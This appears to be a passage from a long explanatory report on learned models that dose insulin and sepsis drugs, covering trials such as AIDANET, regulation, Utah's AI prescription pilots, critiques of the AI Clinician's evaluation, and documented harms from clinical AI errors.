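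Some trials also removed meal announcements. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 20 days on a fully automated system and 20 days on conventional treatment. Time in range was 52.8 percent with automation and 37.7 percent without it, and time below 70 mg/dL was very low in both periods. One person had severe hypoglycemia during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

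These results support unsupervised dosing by the controllers in the trials. They provide little evidence about learned models, which can fail in ways that the equations in most commercial controllers rule out.

### Neural networks that have set insulin doses

Researchers at the University of Virginia ran what they described as the first trial of a neural network that delivered insulin automatically. At a hotel, fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used the network for 20 hours and the predictive controller it imitated for another 20, following their usual routines as closely as possible. Their blood sugar was in range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original controller, according to a news article from the university's health system. The researchers concluded that the network was safe, but said in May 2024 that it needed more research before patients could use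 it.

Fifteen people for 20 hours each is 3,600 five-minute cycles. If a network made a dangerous forecast once in every 10,000 cycles, the hypothetical rate used earlier, the expected number in this trial would be 0.36. The chance of seeing none would be about 70 percent, and higher if the errors came in runs. The trial could show that the network works about as well as the original in ordinary use, but it was far too small to measure rare failures.

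Its successor, AIDANET, has since run outside the hotel. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) followed six adults for a week of AIDANET and a week of their usual care, in random order:

| Measure | Usual care | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | 168 mg/dL | 161 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

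There were no serious adverse events. Time with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from about 13 to 23 minutes a day, still well within the recommended limit of 4 percent of the day. With six participants, neither this increase nor the improvement in time in range is reliable. The participants also spent one day counting carbohydrates and one day using a simpler meal bolus. Time in range was 70.5 percent with the simpler method and 57.1 percent with carbohydrate counting, but one day per person on each method is too little to rank them.

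A larger home study began in September 2025. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a target of 40 participants. They use AIDANET with meal announcements, without them, and with a mixture of the two. The study compares these periods with one on automated insulin delivery without AIDANET. It was due to end on July 31, 2026, but was still recruiting in June.

The trial of a bolus system trained by reinforcement learning has a more cautious design. Its entry on Tundra Space lists a planned enrollment of 16 adults in two groups. All of them use the new system for 18 hours at a hotel, and only one group also uses it at home, for seven days. The entry, last updated in May 2025, has no results.

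*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial in 16 patients, whose average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL with no severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, so other parts of the patients' care may explain part of the fall.

As of November 2026, no marketed insulin system is publicly known to set doses with a neural network. The Virginia networks are still in trials, and Control-IQ, the commercial system built on the same group's earlier work, uses predictive control. An exception is possible, because public documents don't always describe the algorithm. For instance, a database entry on the FDA's December 2025 clearance of the Omnipod 5 algorithm has "N/A" under machine learning, which could mean that the algorithm uses none or that the manufacturer disclosed none.

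### Checking a copy against the original

The network in the hotel trial is easier to check than the forecasters that learned false drug effects. It was trained on the doses of an existing controller, so engineers can find the correct dose for any input by running that controller. They can invent a patient with a glucose of 65 mg/dL and 3 units of insulin on board, run both programs and compare the doses without putting anyone at risk.

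Patient records show only what followed the dose the patient took, so a model that learns physiology from them has no reference for checking its predictions about other doses.

Rodrigues and colleagues report that, in a retrospective comparison, 99 percent of the small automatic boluses from AIDANET's network differed from the earlier algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units. There were no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. For the example patient, 0.0317 units lowers glucose by about 1.3 mg/dL. That is a small effect for one dose, but if every five-minute dose erred by that much in the same direction, the total would be 0.38 units an hour, enough to lower glucose by about 15 mg/dL.

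The 99 percent figure doesn't limit how large the differences can be in the other 1 percent of doses, which is about three doses a day if the network gives one every five minutes. A comparison on recorded data also can't show how differences build up. Once the copy gives a different dose, the next glucose reading is different too, and after a few hours the copy may face a situation that the original would have avoided. Testing both programs on simulated patients for days at a time can reveal this.

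A faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes, and it can control glucose better than the original only by accident. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's Center for Diabetes Technology, said in the university's article that a neural network could learn from the data of the person wearing the system. That could improve treatment, but it would remove the main advantage of imitation, because comparing the network's doses with the original's would no longer show whether a difference was an improvement or a hallucinated prediction.

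### What regulators require

In the United States, no rule requires a person to approve each insulin dose. The main rule grew out of the FDA's December 2019 authorization of Control-IQ, which created a new device category, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) defines this as a device that automatically calculates drug doses from glucose and other measurements and commands a pump to deliver them. These controllers are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A manufacturer can bring a similar controller to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold, without going through the full approval process for class III.

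In exchange, the manufacturer has to meet a list of conditions:

- Clinical data must represent the intended users and realistic situations, and a separate study must show that users can operate the device safely.
- The controller may take readings only from glucose monitors, and send commands only to pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose or otherwise accepted.
- It must keep treatment safe when a connection fails, and continue to operate safely when it receives data outside the specified limits.
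- The manufacturer must identify the hazards, show that it has a control for each one and test those controls in the finished device.
- The device must store its commands, malfunctions, alarms and connection failures for later investigation.
- The labeling must describe safety results, such as how often severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the trial.

Omnipod 5 illustrates the condition on lost connections. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it gives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin until a valid reading arrives, according to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of device clearances. The FDA's guidance calls this kind of state a "fallback mode", which a device enters after it detects a fault. The system does not detect a hallucinated prediction as a fault, because the sensor is connected and the readings are within limits, so it continues in its normal mode.

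The rule has other gaps for learned models. It sets no maximum dose and specifies no test of whether a model has the direction or size of insulin's effect right. The minimum event log includes each command but not the forecast behind it, so an investigator might see that the controller ordered 3 units of insulin but not that it had predicted a glucose level of 240 mg/dL. The FDA can still ask about any of this when it reviews how the manufacturer controls hazards.

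Clinical trials can also miss rare harm. If 100 people use a system for six months and none has severe hypoglycemia, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 cases per 100 users a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The rule therefore lets the FDA require data collection after a product goes on sale. When the agency authorized Control-IQ, it warned that the system could still miscalculate doses despite the reliability checks, MobiHealthNews reported.

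The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, which is not binding, covers a wider range of drugs, including anesthetics and drugs that control blood pressure. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to study how differently patients respond to the drug, how one patient's response changes over time, and how disturbances such as a meal or another medicine affect that response, including in the worst clinical conditions. But the agency states that the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and tells manufacturers to discuss such designs with it individually.

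The European Union classifies closed-loop treatment devices more strictly. Its Medical Device Regulation puts them in class III, the highest risk class, and an independent body has to certify them before sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The people overseeing it must be able to understand, override or stop the system, but they do not have to approve every dose. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

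### Prescribing without a doctor

Prescribing software comes under different laws, which generally let only licensed people prescribe. Utah has made the best-known exceptions. Since around the start of 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

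The program doesn't let the AI choose a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from starting a drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances. The company also excluded injectable drugs, including insulin. However, renewing a dose unchanged is still a dosing decision. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated, last year's dose of a drug that the kidneys remove may now be too high.

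A licensed clinician was still authorizing every renewal seven months into the program. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97 percent.
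- The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent. Physicians agreed in 69 percent of those cases and considered the rest overly cautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. High agreement alone is also hard to interpret, because both automation bias and good advice produce it.

The figures give an idea of what human approval adds. Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend 72 renewals, including about 2 that neither physician would accept. The company plans to check only 10 percent of cases in the next phase, so at the same rate the checks would include only one such renewal in about every 500 requests. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that the AI may act alone in a class of drugs after doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in it, whereas *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription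 Renewals* (2026) gives the threshold as the first 250 patients.

A second Utah program goes further. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering prescriptions for new acne treatments that an AI picks after scanning the patient's face and reading their medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews afterward. After that, a physician checks at least 10 percent once a month. If the AI then started making the same mistake in every prescription, it would make about 10 mistakes for each one a physician saw.

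That may be acceptable for eight creams and gels whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be reckless for insulin, where a mistake can kill the same day. Each acne prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a survey by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that US states expect licensed people to remain accountable even where AI delivers some of the care. Accountability may encourage companies to be careful, but a wrong prescription can still reach the patient if nobody reads it first.

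Federal proposals could extend these powers to doses. The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the technology. The bill doesn't specify which drugs the AI could prescribe or whether a physician would have to review its decisions, according to *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), a page from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. David Schweikert. As of August 2026, the bill had been in committee since January 2025, according to the legislation tracker Modern Action. Federal health officials were also considering rules for generative AI devices, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

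A government research program comes closest to letting a language-based system set doses. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, is paying teams to build AI agents for heart failure that can adjust medications autonomously. According to BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI* (2026), an agent could increase a drug's dose, which a cardiologist might now do by telephone. The agency has selected the teams and hired a Johns Hopkins laboratory to evaluate their systems independently, but FDA authorization remains a goal.

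The program also funds a supervisory AI to monitor the agents once they are in clinical use. Unlike a person, it could check every decision without getting tired. But if it was trained on the same kind of records as the agents, it could make the same mistakes about a drug and approve the dose for the same wrong reason.

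## A learned sepsis dosing policy and its unsafe recommendations

The AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London that recommends drug doses for sepsis, is the best-known learned dosing policy outside diabetes. Its designers used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need agreed correct answers to train on. This suits sepsis because doctors still dispute the best doses.

Critics found that policies of this kind sometimes gave dangerous advice. The advice was for patients whose treatment had already ended, so no one received a dose or was injured because of it.

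In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if those aren't enough, a vasopressor such as norepinephrine. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the traditional goal as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mm Hg. It puts hospital mortality in septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, at over 40 percent. Too much or too little vasopressor is dangerous, and excess fluid can also damage the organs.

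### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs received. A clustering program then sorted the blocks into 750 states, each a group of similar patients.

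Five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels give 25 possible dose combinations. The lowest level of each means none is given, and the other four divide the doses doctors gave into quarters. The top vasopressor level covers all doses above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

For every state and dose, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each other state four hours later. They assigned 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 points if the patient died. From the counts, the program calculated the value of each dose. When the stay continues into another block, this is

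value of a dose = 0.99 × Σ (probability of next state × value of next state)

The factor of 0.99 makes later outcomes count slightly less. In each state, the policy recommends the dose with the highest value.

Suppose 200 patients in one state got a moderate vasopressor dose, and 160 moved to a state worth 60 points and 40 to a state worth −20. The estimated value of that dose is 0.99 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 20), or about 44 points. Five other patients in the same state got a very high dose, and all five moved to the 60-point state. The estimated value of the high dose is 0.99 × 60, or about 59 points, so the policy recommends it. But if the two doses were equally good, there would still be a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that all five patients would improve.

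The number 59 is a hallucinated prediction because nothing in it shows that it comes from five patients instead of 200. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, so this example would just qualify for inclusion. Choosing the best of many doses makes the problem worse, because the highest value is often high by chance.

Another group rebuilt a learned sepsis policy and found signs of this. Its recommendations for high vasopressor doses appeared to be linked to small samples, and the model predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of a large dose. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) puts confidence bounds on the estimated value of each treatment, which would let a doctor distinguish between the two doses in the example.

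### Judging a policy by patients it never treated

Trying an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from patients whose doctors chose treatments without it. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy.

Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 98 of 100 very sick patients, and 40 of those 98 die. The other two don't get the drug and survive, perhaps because they were less ill than their charts suggested. A new policy would give the drug to nobody. Only two patients received what it recommends, so each counts as 50 patients, and the policy's estimated survival is 100 percent, compared with 60 percent under the doctors' decisions. Resampling the records, a common way to measure uncertainty, doesn't reveal the problem, because every sample that includes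 either of the two patients again gives 100 percent.

With several decisions per patient, the weight is a product over all of them:

weight = Π (chance that the policy gives this dose ÷ chance that doctors give it)

If the policy allows only one dose per state, a single disagreement between the doctors and the policy makes a patient's weight zero. If the doctors have a 50% chance of matching the policy at each decision, they have a 1 in 8,192 chance of matching it 13 times in a row.

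Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis policy on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had nonzero weight in the evaluation, and their stays lasted 3.7 blocks instead of the usual 13. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. With one estimation method, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy, because patients who received neither drug were healthier to begin with.

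The AI Clinician's designers softened their policy for the evaluation so that it gave the recommended dose 99 percent of the time and the other doses 1 percent of the time in total. This keeps every patient in the calculation but hardly changes how much most of them count. If the 1 percent is spread evenly over 24 doses, a single disagreement between the recommended dose and the dose a patient received still makes the policy's part of that patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

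They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5 points, against 56.9 for the doctors. If stays lasted 14 blocks, as they did on average in Boston, the doctors' score corresponds to a mortality of about 18 percent, close to the 16.4 percent of these patients who died in hospital. The policy's score would correspond to about 2 percent, or 8 percent if later outcomes counted in full. Such a large fall from adjusting two treatments is hard to believe, and probably reflects the method more than the policy.

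Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and rose as doses differed from them in either direction. This pattern is not independent confirmation of the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same U shape for a policy of random doses and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the pattern can appear even when the recommendations are useless.

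Wighton's press release for the university, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, gave the public a much more confident picture.

### Advice to withhold treatment

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Doctors treat almost all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The program had almost no records of untreated patients to correct its estimates, and it valued minimal treatment above the aggressive treatment with known poor results. The same confounding by treatment makes insulin appear to raise glucose, and here it could lead a program to withhold a drug from someone who will die without it.

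Limiting the treatments a policy can choose from can also distort its recommendations. When the researchers let a program decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had identified patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared after the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

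The policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering with different random starting points, using 100 groups each time, and the resulting recommendations agreed with the first run's only 26 percent of the time. A patient's recommended dose could therefore depend on the random starting point.

These experiments tested a system closely related to the AI Clinician, not the published program itself. Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote the paper.

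Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) directly criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They rebuilt the method from its published description and examined its advice for individual patients. One patient's blood pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of the period between hours 20 and 35, but the program recommended neither fluids nor a vasopressor.

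Jeter and colleagues also feared the opposite mistake, that the AI Clinician would recommend a vasopressor for someone with normal blood pressure. Suppose a patient's pressure falls at one o'clock, a nurse starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers by two. The average over a four-hour block may be normal, so the patient appears in the record as someone with normal pressure who received the drug and did well. Jeter and colleagues argued that nothing in the AI Clinician's design prevented it from learning this error, though they didn't show that it had.

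They partly blamed the reward, which depends only on survival and doesn't directly reward the program for keeping blood pressure up in the meantime. *TECM* (2025), which assesses learned policies for giving heparin in surgical sepsis, likewise argues that rewards based only on the final result are not enough for medicine.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered most of these points:

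- Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, with one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Nobody could judge the AI Clinician from one "cherry-picked" patient, whose own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours.
- If the AI Clinician had simply learned to avoid treatment, it would mostly recommend no drugs. It recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.
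- Raising blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival, so a reward for better readings could teach the wrong lesson.
- The program chose among doses that doctors used relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of the recorded decisions matched its advice.

The first two replies are convincing. In the test hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30 percent. The withheld treatment that Jeter and colleagues found therefore isn't typical of the published policy. The last reply is weaker, because it leaves 237 states where at most one decision in 20 matched the advice. None of the replies removes the doubt about the estimated value, and Komorowski and colleagues agree that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

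They conceded that the program "could have learnt some incorrect decisions" about vasopressors and said it was far from ready to set doses for patients.

### Counting hazardous recommendations

A later paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), counted dangerous recommendations directly, which avoided the problem of estimating survival. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's designers, defined four hazards from expert opinion and earlier research, then checked 984,269 data points from the Boston database. The table gives their definitions and how often doctors made each decision. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

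| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
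| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, over 10 liters of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Doctors made a hazardous decision at 21,489 data points, or 2.2 percent of the total, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. The AI Clinician did better than the doctors on three hazards, and the difference in the table's third row was not statistically significant.

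Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. The new version recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12 percent fewer than the doctors made. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 points, partly because the new score deducts points that the old one didn't. The original version's interquartile range was 99.5 to 99.5, but as with the two untreated survivors, the lack of spread is not a reason for confidence.

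These results favor the policy, but less than the totals suggest. Doctors left more than half of the very low pressures in the first row largely untreated, and carelessness is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill, so doctors may have deliberately tolerated the low pressure. Some other patients were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment, although the team had tried to exclude them. A few patients with high pressure may have needed it, for example after bleeding around the brain. The count for doctors therefore includes decisions that were correct for reasons missing from the data.

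This count uses recorded data, like the comparison of AIDANET's network with the earlier algorithm, so it can't show what would have happened if patients had received the policy's doses. The count also comes from the data used to train the program.

Even after retraining, about one in 52 recommendations was hazardous by the team's own definition. A penalty discourages a dose without forbidding it, and a policy that gives every patient in the same state the same dose can't easily treat a patient at 54 mm Hg differently from one at 60. An output constraint could check each patient's actual pressure and block any dose that met the team's definition of hazardous. It would also block such doses when they were right for unusual patients, unless a doctor could override it.

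### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

A dose that is reasonable in itself can be dangerous if it differs sharply from the previous one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) points out that learned sepsis policies consider only the patient's current state when they recommend a vasopressor dose. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a paper on a simulated sepsis problem for testing algorithms, notes that abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, so doctors change the dose gradually.

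A policy with separate states can change the dose abruptly when a patient moves from one state to another. Suppose a patient's readings are near the boundary between two states, and the policy recommends 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one and 0.50 in the other. A small change in heart rate could then multiply the dose by ten, and a small change back could cut it again. The AI Clinician's 48 variables include the drugs already given, but its reward depends only on survival, so training doesn't directly penalize the jump.

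One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × |new dose − previous dose|

where λ sets the cost of a change. The Cambridge insulin controller described earlier penalizes changes in the insulin rate for a similar reason. As with the hazard penalty, this makes large jumps rarer but doesn't rule them out.

A hard limit on dose changes prevents sudden large ones, but it also delays urgent increases. If the dose may rise by at most 0.10 per decision, going from 0.05 to 0.50 takes five decisions. With four-hour blocks, the patient would reach the full dose 16 hours after the first increase, which is too late for someone whose blood pressure is collapsing. A safe limit on vasopressor changes therefore needs much more frequent decisions and an exception for emergencies, and perhaps a stricter limit on decreases than on increases.

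Researchers are also trying limits based on the patient's condition. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) trains a policy to keep blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, below 8.5 mmol/L, and penalizes high vasopressor use. The paper calls the limit conservative, but doctors treat lactate above 2 mmol/L as a sign of septic shock, so a patient could become very ill before reaching 8.5. A lactate limit also doesn't directly prevent a sudden jump in dose.

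### From one hospital to another

A policy can also fail through distribution shift when it moves to another hospital. The AI Clinician's estimated value was high in both Boston and the 128 other hospitals. But Jeter and colleagues noted that mortality nearly doubled among Boston patients who received up to 1.2 liters less fluid than the program advised, while it hardly changed among such patients in the other hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was much smaller and therefore noisier, and that doctors don't know whether restricting fluid is harmful. Both explanations are plausible, and the uncertainty about restricting fluid is another reason to test the program's advice before relying on it.

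A newer project on insulin measures more clearly what happens when a dosing program is moved to a new setting. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, which recommends hourly insulin doses for the first day after heart surgery. "Distributional" means the program estimates the range of results a dose could have, not only the average. Two doses with the same average result can carry very different risks of hypoglycemia.

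Insulin is an easier test case than sepsis drugs. Gottesman and colleagues pointed out that a glucose policy can earn a reward at every step the patient's glucose is in range, whereas a sepsis policy is scored only once the patient has survived or died. Desman and colleagues evaluated GLUCOSE with a second model that predicts the total reward the policy would earn, so they didn't need patients whose whole treatment matched the policy's recommendations. But the second model also learns from past records, so it can be wrong about doses that doctors rarely gave.

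The program was trained on 5,228 patients from one database, then tested on 920 others and on 649 patients from a separate multicenter database.

| Measure | Original database | Separate database |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward, GLUCOSE | 0.0 | −0.63 |
| Reward, treating clinicians | −1.29 | −1.02 |
| Average difference from specialists' doses, GLUCOSE | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |
| Average difference from specialists' doses, treating clinicians | 1.97 units | 2.24 units |

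GLUCOSE beat the treating clinicians on every measure, but its advantage in reward shrank by 70 percent in the separate database, from 1.29 to 0.39. The change of database may not explain the whole drop. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose the one that scored best on the original test patients, so its score on those patients was probably too high.

The specialists were two endocrinologists who recommended doses for ten patients from each database. They could see the whole record, including how the patient's glucose had responded to each dose, while GLUCOSE received only the current state. Six other clinicians with the same access as the endocrinologists matched their doses about as closely as GLUCOSE did, with no significant differences. Two senior intensive care doctors then rated all the recommendations without knowing their source, and judged those from GLUCOSE at least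 as safe as the clinicians'. A comparison of 20 patients can show that GLUCOSE usually recommends reasonable doses, but it would probably miss a rare dangerous one.

GLUCOSE's doses differed most from those of treating clinicians at glucose levels around 140 mg/dL. In the original database, clinicians had given an average of 5.9 units in those cases, while GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. In the short term, a dose that is too low is safer than one that is too high. Physicians would still decide whether to give the dose, and all of these tests used past records.

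In sepsis research, too, policies that score well may not be ready for use on patients. *ICU-Sepsis* warns that policies trained on its simulated patients haven't been tested in different settings and may do worse as treatment standards change. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, reports that most of the evidence on AI for managing fluids in sepsis is still retrospective. It describes decision support as appropriate at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before any program treats patients unsupervised.

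Other studies examine what doctors do with the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because its doses differed from the ones doctors had given. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice on sepsis cases and recorded whether they chose a dose the AI had mentioned, a neighboring dose on the grid or something else. It also compared how often they made the optimal choice with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI. A bad recommendation could still influence a doctor who rejects it but then chooses a dose close to it.

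## Documented harm from clinical AI predictions

The AI Clinician's hazardous recommendations were for patients whose treatment had already ended. Other medical AI is in daily use, so its mistakes can affect patients. The best-known cases differ in how directly the system influenced treatment and in how strong the evidence of injury is.

| System | Wrong output | Who acted on it | Evidence of injury |
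|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, which summarizes medical documents | An invented history of diabetes and heart disease | Office staff, then apparently a screening service | None; a nurse questioned the record |
| Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis | Low scores for patients who had sepsis | Doctors and nurses | Many missed warnings, but the studies didn't count injuries |
| Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatment | A drug that can cause fatal bleeding, for a patient who was already bleeding | Apparently nobody, because it was a test case | None reported |
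| ChatGPT | Possibly, sodium bromide as a substitute for table salt | The patient | Poisoning and three weeks in the hospital |

None of these systems sets a dose by itself. Automated insulin devices do, and some of their faults have injured people. But the best-known recalls involved sensors, ordinary software and input screens rather than learned predictions.

### An invented history of diabetes

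In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) linked the invitation to a summary in the man's medical record written by Annie, a program from Anima Health.

The man had recently gone to the hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary omitted the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with doses. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

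Matthew Noble, a spokesperson for the National Health Service (NHS), called this a one-off human error. He said a staff member had noticed the mistakes and was correcting the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. The two accounts are compatible. The reviewer had already spotted the problem, so the human check did not fail because of automation bias.

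Anima didn't answer Nolan's questions, so it isn't clear what caused the error. The address looks like placeholder text, so a sample document may have gotten into the system by accident. In that case, Annie may have summarized the wrong document accurately, which would be an ordinary software fault. If Annie instead received the tonsillitis letter and wrote about angina, it hallucinated.

The man received no treatment for the invented diseases. A nurse asked him about the diabetes at a routine blood test the next day, and they found the summary. But the entry could have misled any person or program that later used the record to choose a drug. Like an insulin controller with a false sensor reading, a dosing program could have calculated correctly and still caused harm, in this case by giving a healthy person diabetes drugs.

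Anima had registered Annie as a Class I medical device, the UK's lowest risk category, and was seeking a stricter classification. The blog rationals describes July 2026 guidance under which software that records medical consultations isn't a medical device if it only summarizes or suggests codes for a clinician to review. If the same reasoning applies to document summaries, a program like Annie could fall outside the device rules as long as a person is supposed to check its work. The blog also cites a 2026 survey that asked family doctors who use consultation-recording software for their impressions but did not measure error rates. Nearly a third said that mistakes occurred often or always, and one in seven described errors with significant or critical consequences.

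Faults unrelated to hallucination have affected far more NHS patients. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) lists a breast screening system failure that affected 122,000 women and a code-mapping error in QRisk2 that affected 270,000 people. QRisk2 is a formula that estimates a person's risk of heart disease. Because of the mapping error, it could receive the wrong medical history, which would have made its estimates wrong even if the formula were perfect.

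The Independent's *Error means 55,000 patients require diabetes retests after potential misdiagnoses* (2025) reports that a laboratory fault in Trinity Biotech's blood analyzers produced inaccurate diabetes test results, and that at least 55,000 tests had to be repeated. Some patients were falsely diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and took drugs they didn't need, a harm that Annie's summary might also have caused.

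### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

Epic Systems sells the record software that 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems use, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the company released a model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A high score can trigger an alert, and staff then decide whether to examine or treat the patient.

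Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores Epic's model gave in 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. In a comparison of one patient who develops sepsis with one who doesn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63 percent of the time, a measure called the AUROC. Guessing would get 50 percent. Epic's fact sheet gave 76 to 83 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

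*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research in admitted patients where the model's alerts caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and 12 percent of alerts were correct. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would catch 23 of them, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms. In the paper's own test, at two emergency departments in Houston, the median warning time was zero minutes.

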